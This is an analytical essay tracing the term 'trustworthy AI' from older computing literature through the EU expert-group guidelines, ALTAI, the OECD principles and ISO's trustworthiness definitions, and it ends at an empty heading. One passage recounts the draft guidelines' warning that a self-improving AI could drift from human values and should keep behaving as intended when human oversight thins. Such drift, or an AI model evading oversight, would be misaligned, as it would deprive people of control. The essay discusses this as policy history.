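# How the vocabulary of trustworthiness shaped what AI standards require

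## What AI standards are, and what "trustworthy" meant in computing before 2018

"Trustworthy AI" is an umbrella term for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to rely on. Since 2018 the European Union, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the US standards agency NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have used it to describe the kind of AI they want. The term began in policy guidelines and now appears in the EU's AI Act of 2024 and in the titles of standards. Standards are documents in which expert committees set out what a product or an organisation has to do and how others can check it.

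In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say that "trustworthy AI" is "not a slogan". In their account, the AI Act turns it into binding obligations, and standards turn those obligations into tasks that an engineer can carry out and an auditor can inspect. Even if this is right, it is unclear how much the word itself contributed. Product-safety law and quality management are older than "trustworthy AI" and could well have produced rules on risk assessment, testing and record-keeping whatever term was used.

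### Laws, frameworks and standards

An organisation can use whichever parts of a voluntary framework it finds useful, whereas a law binds everyone within its scope and public authorities enforce it. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), a guide to designing machines that join computing to sensors and motors, is typical in that its users may leave out any listed concerns they consider irrelevant to their system.

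Standards are voluntary too, but on stricter terms. The drafting rules that ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission explain that a standard by itself obliges nobody to follow it, and that the obligation comes from a law or contract that refers to it (ISO/IEC, 2021). But a firm that claims to conform to a standard has to meet every requirement in it.

Product standards set requirements for a thing. In an example from ISO/IEC, a committee writing a standard for tables could require four wooden legs, or it could require that the table pass stated tests of stability and strength. ISO and IEC want committees to use tests wherever possible, because tests leave manufacturers free to design a better table. For the same reason, they usually keep the manufacturing process out of product standards, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, where an inspector may have to observe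 the manufacturing as well as test the finished vessel.

Management system standards apply to the organisation rather than the product. An auditor looks at policies, risk assessments, staff training and internal reviews, and does not measure how often the product fails. A separate part of the ISO/IEC directives (ISO/IEC, 2021) requires all such standards to share clause numbers, clause titles and core text. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard published in 2023, therefore has the same structure as the standards for quality and information security. A company could satisfy all of its clauses and still sell an AI system that performs badly.

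Writers of AI standards have reasons to specify processes rather than results in any case. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that providers often do not control all the data behind it. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would also be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A "horizontal" standard, meaning one for AI in general, can therefore require a robustness test but cannot set a pass mark that makes sense in every sector. Bisconti and Galisai would leave the pass marks to separate standards for each sector.

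### "Shall" and "should"

The choice of verb in a standard determines what is required. "Shall" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation, which a firm may ignore and still claim conformity. "May" gives permission, "can" states a possibility, and "must" refers to constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. The distinction between "shall" and "should" is less clear in a dispute. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, warn that judges and contract partners might expect a firm to have known and followed content that is not formally binding.

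For a word like "trustworthy", another drafting rule matters more than the verbs. ISO/IEC allow only objectively verifiable requirements and forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A committee also may not specify stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. "The system shall be trustworthy" would fail the verification rule. Anyone who wants the word to affect requirements has to break it down into things an outsider can check, and a list of properties is the obvious way to start.

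ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are not allowed to contain requirements or recommendations. A Technical Report on trustworthiness can still spread its vocabulary through an industry.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

European law gives "harmonised standards", which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, a legal weight that ISO cannot give. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that names the legal provisions needing support and sets deadlines. For the AI Act, the request goes to CEN and CENELEC, whose Joint Technical Committee 21 drafts the text. An annex to the standard, Annex Z, maps its requirements to the legal provisions they support, and consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping. The national standards bodies comment and vote. The Commission then assesses whether the standard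 satisfies the law and the request and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

A standard gains legal effect when it is cited in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised standards*, firms may demonstrate compliance by a different technical solution, but they lose the presumption and, according to EU-OSHA's *European standards*, have to prove for themselves that the product meets the law. That burden is the main reason a "voluntary" standard can end up governing most of a market.

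In a checklist for standard writers, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to requirements in the relevant legislation, and forbids standards to imply a wider one. If the law did not cover a property, but a committee added a clause on it because it appeared on a well-known list of trustworthy characteristics, the clause could still be good engineering, though it would bring the firm no legal benefit. A cited standard may also not cover every necessary aspect, and KAN's *Presumption of conformity* advises users to check what the standard leaves out.

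### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the attitude a person or institution has when relying on something. Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving that reliance, and either can exist without the other.

*Trust in Cyberspace* (1999), by the US National Research Council's Committee on Information Systems Trustworthiness, describes a break-in at the US Naval Academy in December 1994. Intruders installed "sniffers", programs that capture network traffic, on the academy's servers and compromised its password files. Anyone who typed in a password before the break-in was discovered trusted a system that was not trustworthy. The opposite can also happen. Bill Gates's "Trustworthy Computing" memo of January 2002, which The Register printed in full under the headline *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), describes a user who will not add a new application for fear that it might destabilise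 the machine. If the application would have run without trouble, it was trustworthy but the user did not trust it.

An audit can assess trustworthiness, at least in part, by examining the system and the people who build it. Measuring trust requires a survey, and a company can raise trust by advertising. The committee observed that the popular press and advocacy groups shape perceptions of trustworthiness, and that hackers make better newspaper stories than whatever causes most outages.

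### The word in computing, 1999 to 2018

*Trust in Cyberspace* studied "networked information systems", such as the telephone network and the Internet, to set a research agenda. The committee, chaired by the computer scientist Fred B. Schneider, called such a system trustworthy if it does "what people expect it to do—and not something else" despite environmental disruption, mistakes by users and operators, and hostile attacks. The words "not something else" rule out a system that does its job but also leaks data or runs an intruder's code.

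In the executive summary's wording, the system does what is "required" rather than what is expected. Engineers can write down a requirement and test against it, whereas expectations vary from person to person and may be unreasonable. ISO later based its own definition on the expectations of "stakeholders".

After the definition, the committee listed correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability, and warned that these dimensions conflict with one another. A system that denies all access keeps its data confidential but is available to nobody. Copying a component to several sites makes a service more reliable but gives an attacker more places to try. The committee chose a new word for the whole set because each existing technical term belonged to a professional community with its own priorities.

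The committee recognised that testing can reveal a flaw but cannot show that none remain, and that the mathematical methods of the day worked only for small systems or specific properties. All the known methods also assumed that designers know in advance what "correct" behaviour is, which the committee thought unrealistic. It also observed that buyers and sellers responded best to properties they could easily evaluate, such as reliability, and neglected security, which is hard to quantify. Any list that combines measurable and unmeasurable properties risks the same neglect of the unmeasurable ones.

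With Gates's memo, trustworthiness went from a research goal to a company order. He defined Trustworthy Computing as computing that is "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony", and named three key aspects: availability, security and privacy. He added that trustworthiness was a much broader concept than security. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security specialist Michael Howard recalls that Craig Mundie, an executive, had proposed a different list of four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Gates's aim also differed from the committee's. He wanted customers to trust the software, because otherwise its features would not matter.

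Because of the order, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development for February 2002 and take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that draws on a New York Times report. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* credits the memo with the company's Security Development Lifecycle, a procedure for catching security problems during development rather than afterward. Both measures concern security, only one of the listed aspects. Outside Microsoft, Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) objected that progress towards trustworthiness is hard to judge, unlike progress on performance goals or feature lists.

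Specialists in fault tolerance, who had been working on a common terminology since 1980, saw little need for it. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), preferred "dependability", which they define as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They list five attributes:

- availability, or readiness for correct service;
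- reliability, or continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo modification and repair.

"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Because every system eventually fails, the paper adds a second definition of dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A standard can use this as a criterion if someone has decided what is acceptable. The paper defines trust as "accepted dependence", and says that the acceptance may be unthinking, or unwilling where a user has no alternative.

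Avizienis and colleagues then compared dependability with trustworthiness, survivability and "high confidence", and found that all four had essentially the same goals. They complained that supposedly new concepts for the same things kept appearing. If they were right, "trustworthy" gave engineers in 2004 no concept they didn't already have. Robustness and accountability, both secondary attributes in their taxonomy, later became headings in lists about AI. By then accountability had a much broader meaning than in 2004, when it meant only that the identity of the person who performed an operation was available and intact.

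By 2016 the word "trustworthiness" was in use for industrial machinery. *A Short Introduction into Trustworthiness* (Buchheit, Hirsch and Schrecker, 2018) describes how the Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry association, adopted it in early 2016 as the name for five "key system characteristics" it already had: safety, security, reliability, resilience and privacy. The consortium defined trustworthiness as the degree of confidence one has that a system performs as expected. This definition is closer to trust, since confidence is a state of the observer.

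The first release of NIST's framework, which NIST's *Exploring the Dimensions of Trustworthiness* dates to May 2016, lists the same five properties. Trustworthiness is one of the framework's nine "aspects", and the 2017 edition describes it as concerns about trustworthiness, including security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. Apart from the list, this description is circular. The glossary has no entry for "trustworthiness", and the web page of the NIST programme behind the framework calls it "the combination of" the five. Packt's *Trustworthiness of an IIoT system*, a book chapter on industrial security, attributes a fuller working definition to NIST. That definition starts from the "demonstrable likelihood" that a system performs as designed, then names the same five characteristics as the evidence.

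NIST also tried turning the properties into requirements. For example, it wrote requirements for exchanging timing messages from navigation satellites, including that message delivery shall be reliable, the system shall be fault-tolerant, and a message shall not contain personally identifying information. An auditor can check the last requirement by reading messages. "Shall be reliable" only restates the property, and ISO/IEC would not accept it in a standard without a test and a threshold.

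Explaining "trustworthy" with a list of properties was well established before the large policy documents on AI, but the lists differed. All of them include security. Gates's memo omits safety, and the dependability taxonomy has confidentiality instead of privacy. None of the lists includes fairness, explainability or human oversight. NIST covered controllability and monitorability, which are close to what AI policy now calls oversight, but classed them under the "functional" aspect rather than under trustworthiness.

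### Three tests for the influence of the word

A clause in an AI standard can appear under the heading "trustworthiness" even if that word had no influence on what the clause requires. Three kinds of evidence would suggest that the wording did affect the requirement, but each has another possible explanation that an investigator has to rule out.

Tracing is the most direct method. If a list names transparency, and a later standard requires providers to explain a system's outputs to its users, the list is a plausible source of the requirement. But the clause might have been there anyway. An AI management system standard has clauses on internal audit and management review because every ISO management system standard has them. Other clauses implement an article of law that Annex Z identifies, or cover a property that engineers were demanding before anyone called it trustworthy, as at the Industrial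 Internet Consortium. A trace is therefore convincing only if older safety and quality standards lack the requirement and the drafting history shows that it came from the list. It may have come by way of the law, if legislators took the article from the list, and then the history of the law needs the same scrutiny.

If a property is missing from both the lists and the standards, the vocabulary may have narrowed what the committees considered. But committees also omit properties for other reasons. There may be no reliable test for the property, in which case ISO/IEC's own rules exclude it. The law may not require it, which gives a European committee little reason to add it. Or it may appear under another heading, as controllability does in NIST's framework. An omission would be stronger evidence of the vocabulary's influence if the property could be tested and fell within the scope of the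 law. A property that appears in the requirements but on none of the lists is evidence against that influence.

The last test is whether audits differ in practice where the wording differs. If auditors working from a text about "trustworthy" AI ask for different evidence, or find different faults, than auditors working from a text about "safe" or "high-quality" AI, the wording may be the cause. But the cause could instead be differences in the organisations' legal duties, sector, budget and management. Microsoft changed its development practice after a memo about trustworthiness, but the chairman sent that memo after a year of highly publicised viruses, and in it he told staff to choose security over new features. The same order under another title might have had the same effect. Ruling that out requires a comparison that changes only the wording and keeps the clauses, auditors and legal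 duties the same.

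## The EU guidelines and the OECD principles, 2018 to 2020

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI added fairness, explainability and human oversight to the properties that "trustworthy" had covered in computing. The Commission set up the group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations. It asked them for ethics guidelines for people who develop or deploy AI, and policy recommendations for the EU and its member states.

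*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), written by the lawyer who coordinated the group, describes a very tight schedule. The group first met on 28 June 2018 and published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December. A six-week consultation drew more than 500 comments, and the final text appeared on 8 April 2019. The members had to reach consensus if they could, and anyone who disagreed could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all of them signed.

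### Why "trustworthy"

The Commission had asked for ethics guidelines, and its phrase at the time was "ethical, secure and cutting-edge" AI made in Europe. The group kept "ethics" in the guidelines' title but called the goal "trustworthy AI". Smuha describes trustworthy AI as the framework's "foundational ambition" but does not explain why the group preferred the term to "ethical" or "responsible".

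The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) comes closer to giving a reason. The group argued that citizens and consumers may hesitate to use AI unless it is "demonstrably worthy of trust", and that Europe would then miss much of the economic and social benefit. It also hoped that ethics would help Europe develop "a unique brand of AI". Like Bill Gates's memo, the draft argues for being trusted at least as much as for deserving trust.

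The structure of the draft suggests another reason. It divided trustworthy AI into an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, because well-meaning developers can still cause harm if they lack technical skill. "Ethical AI" would have described only the first component. In *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements*, Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski (2025) make a similar distinction, in which "ethical AI" stresses values such as fairness, "responsible AI" stresses accountability and governance, and both can contribute to trustworthy AI. But they wrote six years after the guidelines, so their distinction may be a result of the group's choice rather than an explanation of it.

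### Components, principles and key requirements

Under the final guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness covering the social setting as well as the technology. The draft had put law and ethics together, and many commenters objected that it confused the two. Smuha reports that a small "legal task force" then went through the text and separated them.

Four ethical principles sit below the components: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. The draft had five, taken from AI4People, a project that had surveyed dozens of existing AI principles, grouped them under four headings from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice), and added explicability. The group dropped beneficence, the duty to do good, when it revised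 the draft, and Smuha counts it among the most controversial points in the group's discussions. The group tied the principles to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It could have presented the same principles and reasoning under the name "ethical AI" instead of "trustworthy AI" without changing them.

The group derived seven key requirements from the principles, down from ten in the draft.

| Key requirement, April 2019 | Topics under it | Closest headings in the December 2018 draft |
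|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plan, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
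| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

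The final guidelines merged eight of the draft's ten headings into four, kept the other two, and added one, on societal and environmental well-being. The draft had already covered environmental harm under the principle of doing no harm. Safety no longer had its own heading. Most of what the US National Research Council and the dependability researchers had meant by trustworthiness (reliability, security, safety) now came under one of the seven headings, and privacy came under another.

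Despite their name, the key requirements are not requirements in ISO's sense, and the guidelines set no tests or thresholds for them.

### From "red lines" to "critical concerns"

Some members wanted the guidelines to name uses of AI that nobody should pursue. *The Rules Governing AI Are Being Shaped by Tech Firms* (2021), a repost of a press report from May 2019, gives the account of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. He says he and another member were asked to draft a list of prohibited uses, which included autonomous weapons and government social scoring, the rating of citizens on their general conduct. According to Metzinger, allies of the technology industry then persuaded the wider group to draw no "red lines".

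The change came before the first public draft, dated 18 December, which already has the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and a note that members could not agree how serious the concerns were. In slides for an event at the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) still listed red lines among the things the guidelines ought to contain, and added that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more".

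A second member, Ursula Pachl, backs up part of his story. She told AlgorithmWatch for *No red lines* that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, had made sure that the term was removed from the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Smuha's account does not contradict Pachl's on red lines. Smuha writes that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most controversial questions, but her examples are artificial general intelligence and the principle of beneficence.

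The passages on social scoring show what the softer wording meant. In its chapter on fundamental rights, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in December that "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", which is a red line by any reasonable reading. Five pages later, under "critical concerns", the group wrote only that large-scale scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose. For scoring in a limited domain, such as schools or driving licences, the draft recommends safeguards, namely transparency and, ideally, a chance to opt out.

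In April the group moved the critical concerns from the ethics chapter to a closing section of examples, next to a list of beneficial opportunities. The final text allows scoring if there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

It also has a general stopping rule, which Smuha quotes. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off between principles, the system "should not proceed in that form". The rule does not name specific uses, so each developer has to decide whether it applies to its own product and has obvious reasons to decide that it does not.

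Judging by the members' own accounts, lobbying and disagreement explain the loss of the red lines better than the term "trustworthy AI" does. The term could have contributed, because a list of properties tells a developer how to build a system well, and an autonomous weapon could in principle be robust, secure and traceable. But the group was already using the term when some members proposed the prohibitions, and the AI Act later banned certain kinds of social scoring while using it too.

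### The passage on longer-term concerns

The group was most divided over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. According to Smuha, members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. They broadly accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but disagreed about whether AGI was such a risk.

The draft has a subsection on the topic, with a warning that members had found it "highly controversial". The group conceded that such scenarios might be very unlikely, but noted that the harm could be very high. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form moral judgements and act on them) and "Unsupervised Recursively Self-Improving" AGI. According to a footnote, a self-improving system that builds ever more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values even if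 its designers had implemented them carefully, because nothing guarantees that its goals stay the same. The group wanted research in this area to follow safety conditions, and invited readers to "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks.

The April text covers this in one short paragraph. It moves the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people believe them to be "unrealistic". It drops the explanation of how alignment could fail and replaces the invitation to "invest resources" with a call for "regular assessments". AlgorithmWatch overstated the change when it reported that the section had disappeared completely, but the argument for treating AGI as a safety problem did disappear. Both versions also assume that existing AI is "domain-specific", a premise that general-purpose models have since made outdated.

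The draft's section on human oversight contains another sentence of interest to safety researchers. It says that systems should "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser", meaning when people correct them less often. The group could list this fairly specific technical property under trustworthiness because the word was broad enough to include concerns about control. However, the group did not agree on how seriously to take those concerns.

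### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger criticized the guidelines as soon as they appeared, in an op-ed for the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel that also circulated in English as *Ethics washing made in Europe*. In the excerpts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls the guidelines a compromise he is not proud of, though still the best in the world on the subject. He also calls them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". In his view, the phrase "trustworthy AI" serves to develop future markets, and its promoters use "ethics debates as elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy".

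Metzinger extended the charge to universities in an interview with Times Higher Education, *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019). He said technology firms were paying for academic work on ethics to create an illusion of action and hold off real regulation. Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out, shared his disappointment and agreed with his remarks on white-washing. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström recommends Metzinger's op-ed.

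Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had a seat in the group. Its policy analyst Daniel Leufer says in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* that the organisation criticised the dominance of industry and pushed for regulation and red lines. The article reports that Access Now also takes money from technology companies, and that the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence on the grounds that they contained personal data.

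Smuha answers the charge of ethics washing by defining it as the use of ethical principles as a substitute for law in order to avoid binding rules. An expert group has no power to make binding rules, and the Commission had explicitly asked this one for voluntary guidelines. Many EU laws already applied to AI, and nobody had declared a moratorium on new ones. The guidelines state that they are not meant to replace or deter regulation. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines came out, the same group published its policy recommendations. It asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

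The reply is partly convincing, but its strongest point depended on what the Commission would do with the recommendations. When the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, many members were disappointed, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, and some asked why they had worked for a year and a half only to see most of their detailed proposals ignored. The EU did pass a binding law in 2024, so if the charge was that voluntary ethics would keep Europe from regulating AI, it was wrong. Metzinger's narrower complaint, that industry representatives weakened particular passages, rests on the testimony of two members, and nobody has answered it in detail.

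### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also called the phrase "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson developed the objection in *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), arguing that trust is a relationship between peers, whereas AI is a set of software techniques for which people and companies should answer. The philosopher Mark Ryan considers three accounts of trust in *In AI We Trust* (2020). Under an affective account, we trust people because we expect goodwill from them. Under a normative account, we hold them to an obligation and feel betrayed if they break it. Ryan argues that AI satisfies neither account, because it has no goodwill and it makes no sense to hold it responsible.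 He accepts that AI could satisfy a "rational" account, where trust is a prediction that the other party will perform, but he considers this only reliance, the attitude we have towards a shelf or a bridge.

The expert group heard a version of the objection during the consultation and added a paragraph in response. Smuha quotes the paragraph, which applies trustworthiness to "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context", including the people who develop, deploy and use the system. The draft had already mentioned trust in laws and in how companies are run. On this reading, "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for AI in the hands of people and institutions that deserve trust. The reading also deals with Metzinger's example, because a government that abuses a robust system still fails the lawful and ethical components.

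*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) offers a way to keep applying the word "trustworthy" to the AI system itself. It starts from the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. On Ferrario's view, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets documented commitments, for example on accuracy or bias, that suit its intended function. An auditor could compare a hospital triage system's accuracy after each update with the documented level.

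Commitments are far easier to audit than goodwill. Engineers had also used "trustworthy" in the sense of justified reliance since at least 1999. Ryan could still object that the commitments belong to the provider who wrote them, since software can't make promises, and he would be right. But the audit is much the same whether the commitments are attributed to the provider or to the system. An auditor has to check what the provider undertook to do, whether the system does it, and whether the organisation would notice if it stopped. The objection matters mainly as a warning against letting the word "trustworthy" shift responsibility from companies to their products.

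### ALTAI, the self-assessment list

The guidelines end with an assessment list, a series of questions on each key requirement. The group had hoped to test the list on several use cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so it published a pilot version and asked the Commission to organise tests. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations could give feedback through a survey, in-depth interviews or an online forum. The group presented the revised Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) in July 2020, as a document and a prototype web tool, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

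Human agency and oversight is a good heading to trace to specific questions because it sounds the least like something an engineer could check. The guidelines distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, people intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. With a human in command, someone oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and whether to use it. ALTAI asks the developer or deployer which of these applies, and then asks about the details. It does not specify what evidence an answer needs, so the second column below lists what an outside auditor could reasonably request.

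| ALTAI question, in paraphrase | Evidence that would support an answer |
|---|---|
| Do people know that a decision or piece of advice comes from an algorithm? | The notices on screen, and a test of whether users noticed and understood them |
| Could users rely on the system too much, and are there procedures to prevent it? | A trial that includes some wrong outputs and counts how often users accept them |
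| Is a human in the loop, on the loop or in command? | Names of the roles that can intervene, and logs showing when they did |
| Have the overseers received specific training? | Training records, and results on cases where the system was wrong |
| Are there ways to detect and respond to harmful effects? | Alert thresholds, incident records and response times |
| Is there a stop button or a procedure to abort safely? | A drill under realistic load that records how long stopping takes and what state it leaves behind |
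| Do controls take account of a system that learns or acts autonomously? | Limits on what it may change or do, and test results after each update |

A developer can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether a system has a stop button, but an auditor would not learn from that answer whether the stopping procedure works. A bank that switches off a credit-scoring model can send applications to its staff only if it still has enough people who know how to assess them. Stopping a machine halfway through a movement may be more dangerous than letting it finish. Human oversight in general presents the same problem, since a reviewer who approves every recommendation in four seconds is still formally in the loop.

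ALTAI is a self-assessment with no pass mark and no outside check, and a firm may fill it in without keeping any of this evidence. Still, its questions are much closer to auditable clauses than the heading "human agency and oversight" is. "There shall be a procedure to abort an operation safely" would be a usable requirement once someone added a test. The group chose the heading, but the emergency stop comes from machine safety and is far older than the guidelines. By contrast, the questions about confusing a person with a machine, or becoming attached to one, are hard to find in the older computing lists and follow from the group's concern with human autonomy.

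Villamizar and colleagues find that engineers still lack concrete guidance on turning the seven headings into specifications, and they sketch a method for an AI hiring platform. Their example specification for explainability requires a plain-language explanation to accompany each model decision. An auditor can use this clause to verify that the explanation exists, but not that it is correct or that a rejected applicant could understand it. Their entry for robustness refers to performance when the inputs are disturbed, but does not state how large a disturbance the system must tolerate or how much accuracy it may lose.

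### The OECD principles of May 2019

The OECD adopted its AI principles a month after the EU guidelines came out. Several members of the EU group also sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission, and Smuha writes that the OECD decided to use the EU group's concept of "trustworthy AI". Forty-two countries adopted the principles, including the United States. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from them. The OECD's shorter text thus brought the term to far more governments than the EU guidelines did.

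There are five principles for AI actors, and they cover most of the same ground.

| EU key requirement | Where the OECD's 2019 text deals with it |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Under "human-centred values and fairness", as a safeguard suited to the context |
| Technical robustness and safety | "Robustness, security and safety" |
| Privacy and data governance | No principle of its own; privacy is one of the human-centred values and one of the risks to manage |
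| Transparency | "Transparency and explainability" |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | "Human-centred values and fairness" |
| Societal and environmental well-being | "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being" |
| Accountability | "Accountability" |

Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference between the two documents, except that the EU's is clearer and more detailed. That seems fair as a general comparison, but the differences in detail matter more to anyone writing a standard. Privacy and human oversight are headings in the EU text, so a committee working through the EU headings will have to write something about each. A committee that starts from the five OECD principles could deal with oversight in a sentence about values. The OECD includes economic growth in a heading, where the EU group has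 social and environmental effects.

The documents also classify traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a result, differently. The EU guidelines put it under transparency, while the OECD's 2019 text puts it under robustness, security and safety, together with a call for systematic risk management throughout a system's life. Risk management is not one of the EU's seven headings, although it is the core of product-safety law. The EU group goes further on auditability, which Smuha says it requires for systems above a certain level of risk, while the OECD principles are too abstract for a company to know what following them involves. The OECD revised its text in 2024 but kept the five principles and the word "trustworthy".

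## ISO defines the word, 2018 to 2023

While the EU's expert group was deriving key requirements from ethical principles, ISO and IEC treated "trustworthiness" as a term that needed a definition. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, began meeting in 2018 and assigned the subject to its working group WG 3. The committee's Technical Report on trustworthiness, TR 24028, came out in May 2020. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The committee called this a working definition that could apply to every kind of AI system. It also described trustworthiness as both a requirement on a system and a continuing process inside an organisation.

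ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), numbered TS 5723, repeats the definition for information technology in general and names 15 characteristics.

| Characteristic | Definition in TS 5723, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Being answerable for actions, decisions and performance |
| Accuracy | Closeness of results to the true or accepted values |
| Authenticity | Being what one claims to be |
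| Availability | Authorised users can reach and use the system on demand |
| Controllability | A human or another external agent can intervene in how the system functions |
| Integrity | For data, no unauthorised alteration; for systems, accuracy and completeness |
| Privacy | Freedom from intrusion into a person's private life or affairs |
| Quality | For data, meeting stated and implied needs; for systems, fulfilling requirements |
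| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions |
| Resilience | Keeping functions going through change, and degrading gracefully where necessary |
| Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance under a variety of circumstances |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Security | Resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts meant to cause harm |
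| Transparency | For information, open and understandable presentation; for systems, openness and accountability |
| Usability | Specified users can reach specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction |

The 2020 report listed 12 of these properties and left out accuracy, controllability and robustness. Neither list includes explainability, societal well-being or fairness, although the text of TR 24028 adds that trustworthiness "also implies fairness" where a system uses machine learning. Both lists begin with "for instance", so a committee may add a property or ignore one.

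ISO and IEC took almost all the definitions from their existing vocabularies. "Quality" for systems comes from ISO 9000, the vocabulary of quality management. "Accountability" comes from a standard on the governance of IT, and "safety" from one on software life cycles. The list therefore draws more on the computing tradition of the 1990s and 2000s than on the EU's seven headings.

### What follows from the definition

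Under ISO's definition, a system is trustworthy only relative to someone's expectations. The same translation app can be trustworthy for a tourist ordering dinner but not for a court interpreter.

A system must also meet the expectations verifiably, which according to ISO/IEC includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. A translation system that never made a mistake would not qualify if nobody could show this. The condition suits standards, since ISO/IEC's drafting rules allow only verifiable requirements. It also favours expectations that are easy to measure, such as response time, over ones that are hard to measure, such as tact. The US National Research Council's committee had seen the same preference among buyers and sellers in 1999.

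The definition sets no level of performance, and TR 24028 explicitly leaves levels of trustworthiness out of its scope. A supplier who promises 60% accuracy and delivers 61% has met a verified expectation, while one who promises 99% and delivers 98% has not. Under this definition, a supplier can therefore become more trustworthy by improving its product or by lowering what people expect of it. TR 24028's chapter on mitigation measures includes a heading on "managing expectations". Lowering expectations can be honest, as when a supplier tells buyers what the product cannot do.

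ISO's definition sets no pass mark, so anyone who wants one has to supply it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition and adds its own eight dimensions, scale from 0 to 4 and thresholds. For example, an AI agent gets the lowest safety score if its rate of unsafe actions is 0.20 or higher. Another team could set that limit at 0.001 and cite the same definition.

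### A satisfied buyer and a harmed third party

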